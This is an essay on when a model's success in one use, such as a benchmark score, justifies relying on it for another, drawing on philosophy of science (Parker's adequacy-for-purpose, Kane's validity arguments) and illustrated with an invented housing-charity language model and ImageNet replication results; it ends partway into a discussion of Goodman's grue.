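# Accepting a model for one aim but not another: when benchmark success justifies wider use

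## What it means to accept a model for a purpose

Model evaluation means deciding whether a model is good enough to rely on, and for what. Economists, climate scientists and people who test AI systems all face the difficulty that a model can be sound for one job and useless for another. For example, most of the business-cycle models that the economist Edward Prescott surveyed in the 1980s describe an economy of many identical consumers. Identical consumers have no reason to trade with one another, so the models predict no trade at all. That is badly wrong, and it makes them useless for explaining trade. But the economist Rodolfo Manuelli defended them for a different job, in a passage that the philosophers Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017) quote in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?* He argued that if what matters is how total consumption and leisure move over the cycle, a model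 that helps explain those movements can help in comparing policies, even if it gets other things wrong.

It is consistent to use the model for totals and refuse it for trade. The choice is harder when the second use is new and nobody has yet seen how the model performs at it. Someone then has to decide whether success in the first use is a reason to trust the model for the second.

### Models and benchmarks

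The word "model" can mean two things. A scientific model is a representation that researchers build to stand in for something else, its target system. Prescott's equations stand in for an economy, and a climate simulation for the atmosphere and oceans. An AI model is a system that has learned its behaviour from data. It may represent a target, as a weather-forecasting network arguably does, or it may just do a task, such as sorting email or writing code. One can usually ask which of a scientific model's assumptions are false and why its builders made them, but an AI model may have no written list of assumptions to examine.

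Developers often judge AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A simple benchmark might contain 500 programming problems, each with tests that a correct program passes, and the score would be the share of problems solved. Because the tasks and the scoring rule are the same for every model, the scores are easy to rank. But a company considering a model to maintain its payroll software wants to know whether the model can do that job, and nobody chose the 500 problems to test that. A climate scientist has a similar problem if she has checked a simulation against the past century's temperatures and now wants to use it to predict rainfall in 2080.

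### Acceptance and belief

People rely on models they do not believe. Philosophers call this kind of attitude "acceptance", though they disagree about how much belief it involves.

Bas van Fraassen defines acceptance in *The Scientific Image* (1980), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* discusses his definition at length. Scientific realists, whom he opposes, hold that accepting a theory involves believing that it is true. For van Fraassen, it involves believing only that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning roughly that its claims about observable things and events are true. A physicist can therefore accept a theory of electrons while staying agnostic about electrons. Accepting a theory also means committing to work within it, to apply its concepts to new phenomena, and to bet that it will be able to account for them. The grounds for this commitment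 can be partly practical, and acceptance can be stronger or weaker. The account explains rather well how scientists can talk as though a theory were true without believing it.

Empirical adequacy is still a lot to ask, because it covers every actual observable event, past and future, including those nobody will ever measure. An economist who knows that people trade cannot believe that a model without trade is empirically adequate. By van Fraassen's standard, she therefore does not accept the model, even while she uses it to compare two tax policies. The encyclopedia's entry reports a similar worry from the philosopher Richard Healey, that scientists accept theories without believing them to be empirically adequate. Van Fraassen, however, was asking what counts as success for science as an enterprise, not advising anyone on which model to use.

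L. J. Cohen's definition of acceptance does not require belief. His *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) treats belief as an involuntary disposition that comes in degrees, and acceptance as something a person does. By his definition, which Engel (2012) quotes in *Trust and the doxastic family*, a person accepts a proposition *p* when she makes it her policy, in a particular context, to reason and act from *p* as a premise, whether or not *p* feels true to her. The standard example is a lawyer who believes that her client is guilty but accepts in court that he is not.

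Cohen also holds that people who accept some premises are committed to whatever they see follows from them. He does not say this of belief. If the economist accepted all the assumptions of her model as premises, she would also have to accept zero trade, because she can see that it follows. So she must accept something narrower, such as "this model's figures for total consumption are close enough to compare these two policies". That is a claim about the model, and it can be true even though the model's assumptions are false.

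Michael Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context but not in another, even where it is relevant to both. The person plans and acts on what she accepts, rather than just pretending it is true or supposing it for the sake of argument. For example, a man planning to build a house might take a certain figure for the cost as given. According to Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Cohen holds that people accept whatever they use as a premise, whether or not they believe it, while Bratman treats belief as the default background and acceptance as a deliberate adjustment of it.

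Engel objects that Bratman's builder still relies on belief, since he reached his figure by estimating what the house would probably cost. The objection seems right, and it also applies to models. People can choose whether to rely on a model, but they have no choice about whether it will do the job, and only evidence bears on that.

Of the three accounts, Bratman's fits reliance on a model best, with Cohen's definition used to specify what the policy consists in. Reliance varies from job to job in two ways. Sometimes the premise changes, since "the consumption figures are close enough" may be true while "the trade figures are close enough" is false. Cohen's account can handle that on its own. But sometimes the premise stays the same and only the setting changes. A water company might accept that a rainfall forecast is accurate to within a tenth when it schedules repairs, but decline to accept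 the same claim when it decides whether to open the gates of a dam, because a mistake there would do far more harm. Bratman's account was made for this second kind of case. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright, who adopt Cohen's definition, say that people accept a theory only for some purposes and never for all. Acceptance in this sense is a decision to rely on something as a basis for reasoning or action in a given context, and it need not involve believing that the thing is true.

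### Why a good test does not confirm the whole model

The best-known argument against the idea that one test could justify accepting a model for every purpose comes from a paper in the journal *Science*. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can verify or validate a computer model of a natural system, such as those in the earth sciences, if those words mean establishing that the model is true.

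Oreskes and colleagues gave two reasons. Natural systems are never closed, meaning that the modeller has never pinned down everything that influences them. Different models can also produce the same output, so the output cannot show which one is right. They held that a model can still be confirmed, by showing that its predictions agree with observations, but that confirmation is always partial. This is partly because access to the phenomena is limited, and partly because a correct prediction does not prove a model true. Suppose a model implies that a river will rise by two metres, and it does. To conclude that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since a false model could have given the same figure, for instance by overestimating both the rainfall and the share of it that soaks into the ground. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that the predictive value of a model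 is always open to question and that models are mainly valuable as aids to thinking and further inquiry.

The philosopher Wendy Parker thinks that even partial confirmation of "the model" is the wrong goal. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) notes that on some accounts a model is a structure or an object, and an object is neither true nor false, as with a mouse that stands in for a human patient in a drug trial. If a model is instead a complicated hypothesis about its target, people usually know from the outset that it is false, because its builders simplified things, idealised them, or put in entities that do not exist. Sometimes they do this on purpose, as when a modeller leaves out a process she knows is at work to see how much difference it makes.

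A little probability shows how awkward this is. Write *M* for the claim that all the model's assumptions are true, and *E* for a good test result. By Bayes' rule,

P(*M* | *E*) = P(*E* | *M*) × P(*M*) / P(*E*).

If everybody knows that *M* is false, P(*M*) is zero, so the right-hand side is zero and no test result *E* can raise the probability of *M*. But the probability of a claim such as "the model's consumption figures will be close enough for this kind of policy comparison" might start at 40 per cent and rise to 80 after a run of good results.

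This matters in practice, as Parker points out. A model described as "confirmed" seems generally reliable, so its users start trusting its other results, including those distorted by its simplifications. Oreskes and colleagues had offered "confirmation" as a cautious alternative to "verification", but it can lead to the same overconfidence.

So the evaluator needs to test something else, such as whether the model resembles its target in particular respects or whether a particular assumption is roughly true. Parker recommends testing a hypothesis about what the model is good for. This approach rightly requires whoever proposes a use to give evidence for that use, and the model's past successes may turn out to be largely irrelevant to it.

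### Does wide success point to truth?

Many philosophers will feel that this leaves something out. Some models work in many different uses, and the obvious explanation seems to be that they represent their targets more or less accurately. Realists make a similar argument about science as a whole, often called the miracle argument, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. If that is correct, success across many uses is evidence that a model is accurate, its accuracy is a reason to expect success in the next use as well, and we no longer need to consider purposes. Parker's own views give the objection some support, since she doubts that a model could succeed reliably across a range of cases by luck and agrees that a highly accurate model is desirable for many scientific purposes.

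Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright reply by looking at what people actually use theories and models for. One use is understanding. The economist Thomas Schelling set out nickels and dimes on a checkerboard and moved a coin only when two-thirds or more of its neighbours were of the other kind. The coins still ended up in separate neighbourhoods. The board yields no predictions about any real city, so empirical adequacy is irrelevant here. Schelling used it to discover that sharp segregation could arise among people with fairly mild preferences.

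Models are also used to manage the world. For some kinds of economic forecasting, the econometrician David Hendry recommends models that are plainly false. The causes in those areas change often and unpredictably, and his cruder models catch up quickly after a change, so they do better than an attempt to model the true causes would. They forecast the quantity of interest reasonably well but get much else very wrong. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright say that insisting on empirical adequacy in such cases is like buying a Swiss Army knife to cut bread, since it costs more than a bread knife and cuts the bread worse. Their own standard, which they admit is trivial, is that a theory has to be right enough about the facts it needs to get right for the job.

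They also explain the benefit of requiring a theory to be generally correct. Someone who knew that a theory was empirically adequate could use any of its observable consequences without stopping to think, much as a shopper might drive hundreds of miles to one store where everything is reliable to avoid judging the local shops one by one. But gaining that knowledge takes an enormous amount of work. It is generally easier to trust a theory where long experience has shown that its results are good enough, and to build prototypes and safety margins elsewhere.

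The reply defeats the idea that a model must be true, or right about most of what people can observe, before anyone may rely on it, but it is less effective against the argument from wide success. Hendry's users can soon compare his forecasts with the actual figures, so they can see how the models are doing without a theory of why they work. For a job that nobody has tried, there is no such record, so it matters a good deal why the model worked before. It may have captured the main causes, large errors may have cancelled in the outputs that people happened to check, or the earlier uses may have been more alike than they looked. These explanations have very different implications for the next use, and a count of past successes does not show which is correct. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright allow for this, since their good reasons for trusting a model include an understanding of what is going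 on that shows why it should get the needed facts right.

In Parker's example, scientists want to know whether their model can simulate, accurately enough, how radioactive material would spread after a breach at a local nuclear reactor, and they want to know before one happens. They can check how the model does with other materials in other places. But if those places have simpler terrain than the land around the reactor, good results there may support the new use only weakly, and Parker concedes that it can be quite hard to say how weakly. The company with a high benchmark score and a payroll system to maintain must likewise decide which evidence from one use counts for another, and how much.

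## Stating the use before judging the model

People have to specify a new use before they can judge whether an old result bears on it. "Maintaining our payroll software" is an incomplete description because it leaves out whether an engineer will check the model's changes before they go live, and how many wrong payslips the company would tolerate. Parker calls her approach the adequacy-for-purpose view, and she spends much of her 2020 article working out what a full description would have to include.

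### One success or reliable success

A model is adequate for a purpose, roughly, if people can use it to achieve that purpose. Parker points out that this could be a very weak demand, which a model would meet if someone could sometimes succeed by using it in some possible way. She defines two stronger kinds of adequacy.

One kind of adequacy is adequacy in an instance, which means that the user of a model achieves her purpose by using it on a particular occasion. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether human greenhouse gas emissions caused most of the warming since 1950. She concludes that they did, and she is right. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often give her wrong answers about other changes in the climate.

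The other is adequacy in a type of use, or context of use, which consists of certain users, a method and a range of circumstances. Here the users must be very likely to achieve the purpose whenever they use the model in that context:

Pr(success | use of the model in that context) ≥ *r*.

The letter *r*, for the required rate of success, is an addition to Parker's definition. She gives no number, because how likely success has to be depends on things like the importance of the purpose.

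Her example is a computer model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near the coast. The users are forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, who follow a particular procedure in their usual circumstances, including working computers and a climate like today's. Their purpose is to predict whether the surge at certain places will exceed a hazardous level within 48 hours. If the model is adequate for this, their predictions will nearly always be right. Neither one correct warning nor good forecasts by researchers with better data would establish that the model is adequate.

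The definition concerns what would happen if people used the model in a given context, so a model can be adequate for a use that nobody has tried. Anyone approving a new use needs to know whether the model is adequate in this sense. Parker also distinguishes how a model would perform with its actual users from how it would perform with ideal users following an ideal method. A developer's demonstration, with expert staff and plenty of time, is probably closer to the ideal case.

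Adequacy is all or nothing, but people can achieve many purposes to a greater or lesser extent, so Parker defines fitness for these purposes. The evaluator ranks the possible achievements from the least that would be acceptable, *P*min, to the most that anyone hopes for, *P*max. The higher the achievement a model is adequate for, the fitter it is. For example, if one model for teaching geography to high school students in Illinois would nearly always raise marks by at least ten points, and another by at least five, the first is fitter. Ranking models by average gain can give a different order. A model that added thirty points in half of the schools and nothing in the rest would average fifteen, but it would not be adequate even for a gain of five, because it would fail half the time.

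### Five things a model has to suit

On Parker's account, a model has to suit five things jointly: the target (T), the user (U), the way the user uses the model (W), the background circumstances (B) and the purpose (P). She calls these the dimensions of a problem space, and an adequate model is a solution to the problem.

She lists three models that fail because of something other than the target. A physical model for teaching is so sensitive that vibrations in the room disrupt it. A mathematical model has very accurate equations, but they are too complex for its users to see the explanation they want. A computer model contains an idealisation that amplifies common errors in its starting data, so its predictions are too inaccurate. Forecasters with a better way of estimating the starting conditions might use the same model successfully. How a model ought to represent its target can therefore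 depend on who is using it and how.

Parker's real-world example is a model of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, which Haasnoot and colleagues evaluated for screening and ranking water policies up to the end of the century. Its results on floods, droughts and their effects had to be accurate enough for that purpose, and it had to run fast because the planners had five years to explore a great many policies. Haasnoot and colleagues also praised it for being transparent and easy to adapt, because they meant to go through the options with the people concerned. A slower, more detailed model might have represented the delta better and still been useless for this job.

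Parker leaves the target (T) out of the problem space for tools such as hammers, which don't represent anything. Some AI models may not represent anything either, but their answers are usually about something, so an evaluator can adjust Parker's approach by setting T to whatever the answers have to be right about.

### Two uses of one model

These definitions suggest a procedure, though Parker does not lay it out as one. Before looking at any test results, the evaluator writes a sentence that fills all five places. She then states what would count as success, how often it must occur, and which cases the use does not cover. Medical device regulators ask for something similar, called intended use, which has its own legal definitions.

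Here is an invented case. A housing charity has a language model that can handle questions about renting, and it is considering two uses. The first is to help its lawyers choose between draft answers that trainees have written:

> Housing lawyers (U), at their desks with the statutes to hand (B), will read up to five drafts in the order the model ranks them and stop at the first one they judge correct (W). They aim to find a correct draft within the first two (P), judged under the housing law of England (T).

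The ranking succeeds if the lawyer stops at the first or second draft and a senior colleague, who has not seen the ranking, agrees that the draft is correct. The charity wants this for at least 90 of every 100 questions. Most failures will delay the lawyer by only a few minutes, since she can recognise a bad draft and read on. The use does not cover homes outside England or any procedure in which the lawyer reads only the top draft.

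The second use is to advise the public with nobody in between:

> Tenants (U) will type a question in their own words into the charity's website and get one answer that no lawyer has checked (W). They will do this at any hour, often with a deadline days away (B), so they can take a next step that protects their position (P) under English housing law (T).

Success now means that the tenant takes a step that a housing lawyer who knew all the facts would have advised. That step may be to phone the charity. The charity wants this in at least 99 of 100 cases, and it separately requires that no more than one in 1,000 tenants lose a legal right by following the answer. The use excludes cases where the home is outside England or a court hearing is within two days.

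Only T is the same in the two sentences. A benchmark of questions on English housing law tests very little of what differs between them, though the shared T would make it look equally relevant to both uses. The model can help the lawyers without writing anything, but to help the tenants it has to detect when a question leaves out the date on an eviction notice, and word its answer so that a frightened person can follow it.

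The exclusions also work differently for lawyers and tenants. A lawyer who sees that a flat is in Glasgow can ignore the ranking, but a tenant may not know that the location matters, so the charity needs a way to identify questions like hers. If it has none, these cases are part of the use even if the statement excludes them, and a test of the use should include them.

A statement of use can be short. *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* gives researchers a sample sentence for reporting how they used a language model: "Used for language editing and initial code drafting, not for final biological interpretation". The sentence rules out a specific use, which many descriptions of AI tools fail to do. But it doesn't include a standard of success, so no one could test the model against it.

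### Four kinds of evidence

Once the evaluator has stated the use, she can treat "this model is adequate for this use" as a hypothesis and look for evidence. Parker describes four kinds of evidence.

Some evidence comes from how a model was built. A climate model that treats the ocean as a simple slab, with no internal movement, cannot show how ocean currents will change, and this is clear without running it. A model's makeup can also count in its favour, as when a species of mouse shares the relevant biochemical pathways with humans and is easy to keep in the laboratory. If the housing charity learned that its model was trained before a major change in the law and cannot look anything up, it could reject the model for questions about that change without testing it.

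The evaluator can also check the components. Engineers sometimes set a requirement for each component in advance, such as one variable falling within 5 per cent of its observed value.

A direct test uses a sample of cases from the target use. To test whether a model predicts the power output of certain wind turbines accurately enough, one can compare its predictions with the actual output on a number of occasions. The strength of the result depends on the sample's size and on whether it is random or unusually easy or hard. The *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation* similarly says that tests of language systems should use the kind of input the system would receive in real use, although testers can relax this somewhat when they are choosing inputs to find out where a system goes wrong rather than whether it performs as required. The charity could draw 200 questions at random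 from its inbox and leave the tenants' spelling as it was.

An indirect test uses other cases, like the trials of the reactor model with other materials in other places. It is often the only kind of test available. For example, at most one of the emission scenarios that climate scientists study will happen, so they cannot directly check their projections for the rest.

Whether a test is direct or indirect depends on the use in question. If the charity tries the model with its lawyers on 200 sets of drafts, the trial is a direct test of ranking drafts for lawyers but an indirect and rather weak test of advising tenants.

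Parker argues that an evaluator often cannot approve a model part by part. For example, if wind raises the sea by 2 metres during a storm and low air pressure raises it by 1, a model that gives 2.5 metres for the wind and 0.5 for the pressure gets the total right because its errors cancel out. If the developers correct only the wind part, the total drops to 2.5 metres and the forecast gets worse. So an evaluator who finds a large error in one part does not know whether it counts against the model until she has some idea of how the model gets its results. Sometimes she also has to look outside the model, because weather forecasters correct known biases in its output.

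A system can also be inadequate even when each of its parts performs well. Suppose the charity's system has a search part, which finds the right passage of law 95 times in 100, and a writing part, which answers correctly 95 times in 100 when it has the right passage. If every failed search leads to a wrong answer, the system is right about 90 times in 100 (0.95 × 0.95). If tenants then act correctly on nine out of ten correct answers, the system succeeds about 81 times in 100. The charity asked for 99, and neither part's test measured whether tenants acted correctly on the answers.

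Haasnoot and colleagues combined several kinds of evidence. They checked, for instance, whether one module correctly placed the water level in a key set of lakes above or below the threshold for serious damage, and whether changes to the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by amounts that experts found plausible. After a series of favourable results, they concluded that the model was adequate, but Parker observes that they did not explain why those results were enough.

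### How a statement of use goes wrong

A statement of use can be so broad that nearly any test seems relevant to it. If the charity had written "legal assistance", it could have cited the model's marks in a law exam, its summaries of contracts or its success with the lawyers' drafts. A broad statement can also let good results on common, easy cases hide poor results on rare, hard ones. Suppose that nine in ten questions are about deposits and repairs, where the model succeeds 98 per cent of the time, and the rest are about eviction, where it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The overall success rate is about 94 per cent, even though the model fails on four in ten questions from people who may lose their homes. One way to check whether a statement is specific enough is to ask whether two people working only from it would collect similar test cases.

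The opposite mistake is to redraw the use afterwards around the cases that passed. Say that the model's true rate of success is 80 per cent on every kind of question, and the charity requires 90. The charity sorts its 200 test questions into 20 topics of ten questions each. The chance that the model gets at least nine out of ten right on a given topic is

10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.38,

so it will probably reach the required rate on seven or eight topics by luck. If the charity now declares that the model was only ever meant for those topics, the model will seem to have passed, although it is no better at them than at the others.

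Narrowing a use is still often sensible. When it is unclear whether a model is adequate for its original purpose, Parker recommends moving to a related purpose that is easier to achieve. This is part of her reply to Joel Katzav, who proposes that scientists use climate models to find real possibilities because it is so hard to show that the models are adequate for precise predictions. But the claim that a model is adequate for a narrower use is a new hypothesis, and it needs evidence other than the results that suggested it. If the charity drops eviction questions because the model did badly on them, it should test the model on a fresh sample of the remaining questions before approving it.

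### Is it fair to blame the model?

On Parker's view, a model that represents its target very well can still be inadequate for a particular use if a careless user misreads it. Some readers will object that this blames the model for the user's failings. Parker replies that the verdict applies only to that context of use, and that the same model may well be adequate in others. Scientists often want to know whether a model will work with the imperfect method they actually have. The verdict also does not imply that the model needs fixing, since training the users better might help more.

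I think she is right, though the verdict alone gives little indication of what to change. To find out, the charity would have to vary one thing at a time, for instance by giving the same questions and answers to lawyers and to tenants. If the lawyers choose the right step and the tenants do not, the answers probably get the law right, and their wording is a good place to start.

Another objection is that the view hides the value of accuracy. It seems to give speed and ease of use as much weight as accuracy, even though computers will get faster and an accurate model would then serve many purposes. Parker replies that some reasons for preferring simpler models, such as the limits of human understanding, may never go away. A model with the wrong practical features can also stop scientists from achieving their goals today.

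That answers the objection for any use that someone has stated. It is less convincing for uses nobody has thought of yet, because accuracy is one of the few qualities that might carry over to them. Parker allows evaluators to study a model's accuracy before they have a particular purpose in mind, so that they can better judge later whether it suits a given purpose. But they still can't make that final judgement until someone names a purpose, and the people who make a resource may never learn what its users want it for.

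### When producers do not know the use

Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose*, argue that people should judge data and data models by their adequacy for particular purposes, not by how closely they mirror the world. A data model is a processed version of data, such as a global temperature record that combines many local ones. The same data can serve several purposes. If wind affects how much rain a gauge collects, a reading may be informative about the rainfall or about the wind. Researchers constantly reuse data, and Bokulich and Parker hold that a dataset's history matters when someone evaluates it for a new use.

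Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, replies that adequacy for purpose can be a poor tool for evaluation when the people who generate data are separate from the people who use them. Her case comes from microbiome bioinformatics, the computer analysis of data about communities of microbes. Keenum and colleagues (2025), who generate genomic data in a neighbouring field, write that they owe reusable data to their future selves and to other researchers.

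The separation could cause trouble. Suppose a laboratory compares the gut microbes of people on two diets, and its software discards any microbe that makes up less than a thousandth of a sample. This does not harm the comparison. Years later, a researcher searches the published data for a rare pathogen and finds none. The laboratory could not have judged whether the data were adequate for her search, because it did not know she would make it. She can judge only if the laboratory recorded what the software discarded.

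Adequacy for purpose can still be the standard for users. A user still has to ask whether the data are adequate for her search, and Bokulich and Parker, by emphasizing history, show her where to look. But this doesn't give producers a standard to work to when they publish, and here Wallis's challenge seems to me a good one. It doesn't help to say that reuse is itself a purpose and that the laboratory should have made its data adequate for it, because "reuse by other researchers" is so broad that any test seems relevant. Producers need more general aims, such as accuracy and a full record of the processing.

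Wallis's argument is about data models, and I am extending it to general-purpose AI models. The situation looks similar because a developer releases a model without knowing most of the ways people will use it. The developer knows how it built the model and the housing charity knows its tenants and their questions, so neither can fill in the statement and gather all the evidence alone.

The charity is in a better position in one respect than the researcher looking for a pathogen, who may have no way to recover what the laboratory discarded. It can put 200 of its own questions to the model this week and have lawyers mark the answers. However, it cannot easily find out how the developer got its advertised scores, or whether the test questions were in the model's training data.

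## What a benchmark score supports, and what each further step assumes

Suppose the developer of the charity's model advertises a score of 92 per cent on 500 multiple-choice questions about English housing law. The charity can use standard statistics to estimate the model's likely score on further questions of the same kind. To justify using the model to advise tenants, it also has to make assumptions about the benchmark, the model and the use, and each assumption needs its own evidence.

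### From the test questions to more of the same kind

The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call the statistical step a generalization inference. It starts from the empirical error, which is the model's average error on the test items:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Here f is the model and n is the number of items. For each item, xᵢ is the question, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(xᵢ) is from the correct one. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the empirical error is the share of questions the model gets wrong. The charity's model gets 40 out of 500 wrong, so its empirical error is 8 per cent.

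What the charity wants to know is the expected error, the average over all the questions that the same source could have produced:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

X and Y are a question and its answer drawn at random from that source, and E means the average over all such draws. Nobody can observe R(f), but R̂(f) is a good estimate of it if three conditions hold. First, the test items must be independent of the model, so the developer must not have trained the model on them. Second, the items must be independent draws from one probability distribution, which roughly means that one unchanging process produced them all. Third, there must be enough items for chance errors to average out. With 500 questions and an error of 8 per cent, the usual 95 per cent margin is about 2.4 points either way. With 50 questions it would be about 7.5 points.

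These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A random sample from a fixed population of questions would also work, for example. When the conditions hold, the charity can estimate one model's expected error and compare the expected errors of several models.

"Of the same kind" has a narrow meaning here. If the benchmark's questions came from law exams, the estimate covers exam questions and not messages from tenants. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a language model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

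Bean and colleagues studied how carefully researchers build benchmarks. They selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models, from 46,114 papers at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and had 29 experts review them. In 12.3 per cent of the benchmarks, all the items came from easily available data, and another 27 per cent relied partly on such data. Only 17.1 per cent drew any items at random from a defined set of possible tasks, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are fairly rough, because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately often. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

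### Contamination

Contamination means the test items, or something close to them, were in the model's training data. It breaks the condition that the items are independent of the model. Suppose 150 of the 500 housing questions were on a website the developer used for training, and the model has memorised all their answers. If it gets 310 of the other 350 right, it still scores 460 out of 500, or 92 per cent. But its error rate on questions it has not seen is 40 out of 350, or about 11 per cent, rather than 8 per cent. Adding more questions from the same website would make the estimate worse.

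Developers can contaminate a test without meaning to. Bean and colleagues point out that a model may memorise part of an answer, or closely related material, without having seen the exact question. Their example is GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models do significantly worse on new problems of a similar kind, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators keep some items back and put a distinctive string of characters, called a canary string, in the published files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training.

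A model can also lose its independence from a test without training on its items, a subtler problem that researchers call adaptivity. If a developer tries fifty versions of a model on the same test and keeps the best one, that version may have scored highest partly because it happened to suit those items.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation or use

Even if the score is uncontaminated, the charity must make further assumptions to draw conclusions about its tenants. People who design exams and psychological tests have faced this problem for much longer than AI developers have, and Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow their approach from one of them, Michael Kane. Kane holds that validity is the degree to which evidence and argument support a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, rather than a property of the test itself. For example, someone's mark in a driving theory exam may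 be good evidence that she knows the road signs but poor evidence that she can park. It makes little sense to ask whether the exam is valid without saying which conclusion the examiner wants to draw.

Kane's method is to state the intended conclusion, list what must be true for the score to support it, look for evidence for and against each item on the list, and then cut the conclusion back to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as

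M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the list of assumptions, and I is the inference. Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, since a single failed span can make the whole bridge useless. If the charity's weak point is the gap between exam questions and tenants' messages, then another thousand exam questions will reinforce the span that was already the strongest.

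Beyond generalization, Freiesleben and Zezulka describe extrapolation from one benchmark to other relevant benchmarks. It requires that performance stays similar across related problems and data sources, and that scores on one metric help predict scores on others. For the charity, this might mean that a model that does well on multiple-choice questions also does well when writing out its answers.

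Conceptualization is the step from benchmarks to a task in general, such as "answering questions about housing law". It requires problems that capture what is essential to the task, data that represent its varieties, and a metric that reflects success at it. For example, if part of the job is to notice that a tenant has left out a date, a benchmark whose questions always state every relevant fact misses something essential. The arguments for this step are mostly conceptual, whereas extrapolation relies mainly on empirical evidence.

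To justify using the model, the charity needs a decision rule, such as "launch if at least 99 of 100 answers lead to the right step". Freiesleben and Zezulka, again following Kane, say the rule has to reflect the costs and benefits of acting on it, be fair to different groups, and not harm the wider system compared with other rules. The charity's rule could be unfair if the model does badly for tenants who write in a second language. It could do wider harm if people stop phoning and the lawyers no longer hear about new kinds of illegal eviction. An interpretation of a score can therefore be sound even when a particular use of the score isn't justified.

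Kane starts with the score and asks how much can be inferred from it, which fits well with Parker's approach of starting with the use and asking what evidence bears on it. Combining them also shows why direct tests are so valuable. If the charity tests the model on a random sample of its own tenants' questions and records what the tenants do next, it needs only the generalization step and the decision. It no longer has to extrapolate from other benchmarks or argue about what counts as housing law in general.

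### ImageNet: good for choosing, poor for predicting

Researchers have tested several of these steps on ImageNet, a benchmark central to computer vision in the 2010s. Models sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, and the best reported error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.57 per cent in 2015. Many people took this as a measure of progress in image classification generally, although researchers had spent years choosing between designs by their scores on the same images. This raised a worry about adaptivity, because the chosen designs might work better on those images than on new ones.

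In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took Flickr photographs from a similar period and gave online workers the original labelling instructions. The models' accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new images than on the original test set. The best model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that helped start the deep learning boom, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent.

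The order of the models hardly changed, however. A simple formula predicts a model's new accuracy from its old one quite well, with both in per cent:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

The network ResNet-152 scored 78.3 on the original images. The formula gives 66.7 for the new ones, and the network scored 67.0.

To find the cause of the drop, Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. In the notation used above, the rise in a model's error is

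R̂new − R̂old = (R̂new − Rnew) + (Rnew − Rold) + (Rold − R̂old).

The term R̂new − Rnew is luck in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 images, the 95 per cent margin is at most about one point, so luck cannot explain an eleven-point drop. The term Rold − R̂old is the effect of adaptivity, the amount by which the old test understated the error on images like its own. Recent models lost slightly less than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if adaptivity were the main cause, because they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues admit that adaptivity might have contributed about equally to every model's drop, and their data cannot rule this out.

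That leaves Rnew − Rold, a difference between the two sources of images, which they consider the likeliest explanation. To show how much small differences could matter, they built three test sets from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled. When they used the images that workers had most often picked as examples of their class, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. When they matched the original test's mix of often-picked and rarely picked images, it was 11.8 points lower. The method of selecting images, which few users would ever hear about, therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

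So ImageNet was better for choosing between methods than for predicting their error rates. For example, a museum that needed 75 per cent accuracy to sort its photographs would have accepted ResNet-152 on its original score of 78.3, but the model scored only 67.0 on new photographs collected in almost the same way. If the museum only wanted the better of ResNet-152 and another network, VGG-19, the original test would have led it to the right choice, since VGG-19 scored lower both on that test (74.2) and on the new photographs (61.9). The original ranking was less reliable for models with similar scores. The model that originally came first was third on the new photographs, and the one that came fourth was first.

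Freiesleben and Zezulka find more evidence that the rankings carry over. Models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other sets of images, and training methods that had raised ImageNet scores brought similar gains on a quite different dataset. They are more doubtful about the step from ImageNet scores to image classification in general. About a fifth of the images have more than one plausible label, but the benchmark accepts only one. To compensate, the challenge let a model make five guesses, which can give odd results. If the official label is "miniature schnauzer", then "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counts as correct. A list with two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign counts as wrong, even if the photograph shows a dog sitting in a street.

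Restricting the conclusion to rankings is a sensible way to defend it, and may be enough for researchers choosing a method. It is much less useful to someone approving a use. The charity can shortlist models by rank, but it asked for the right outcome in 99 cases out of 100, and the top-ranked model may still fall well short of that.

### From a score to a capability

Many different descriptions fit the same benchmark successes, but people often describe them in terms of capabilities, saying that a model can reason or that it understands what other people believe.

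The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a general version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well but imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

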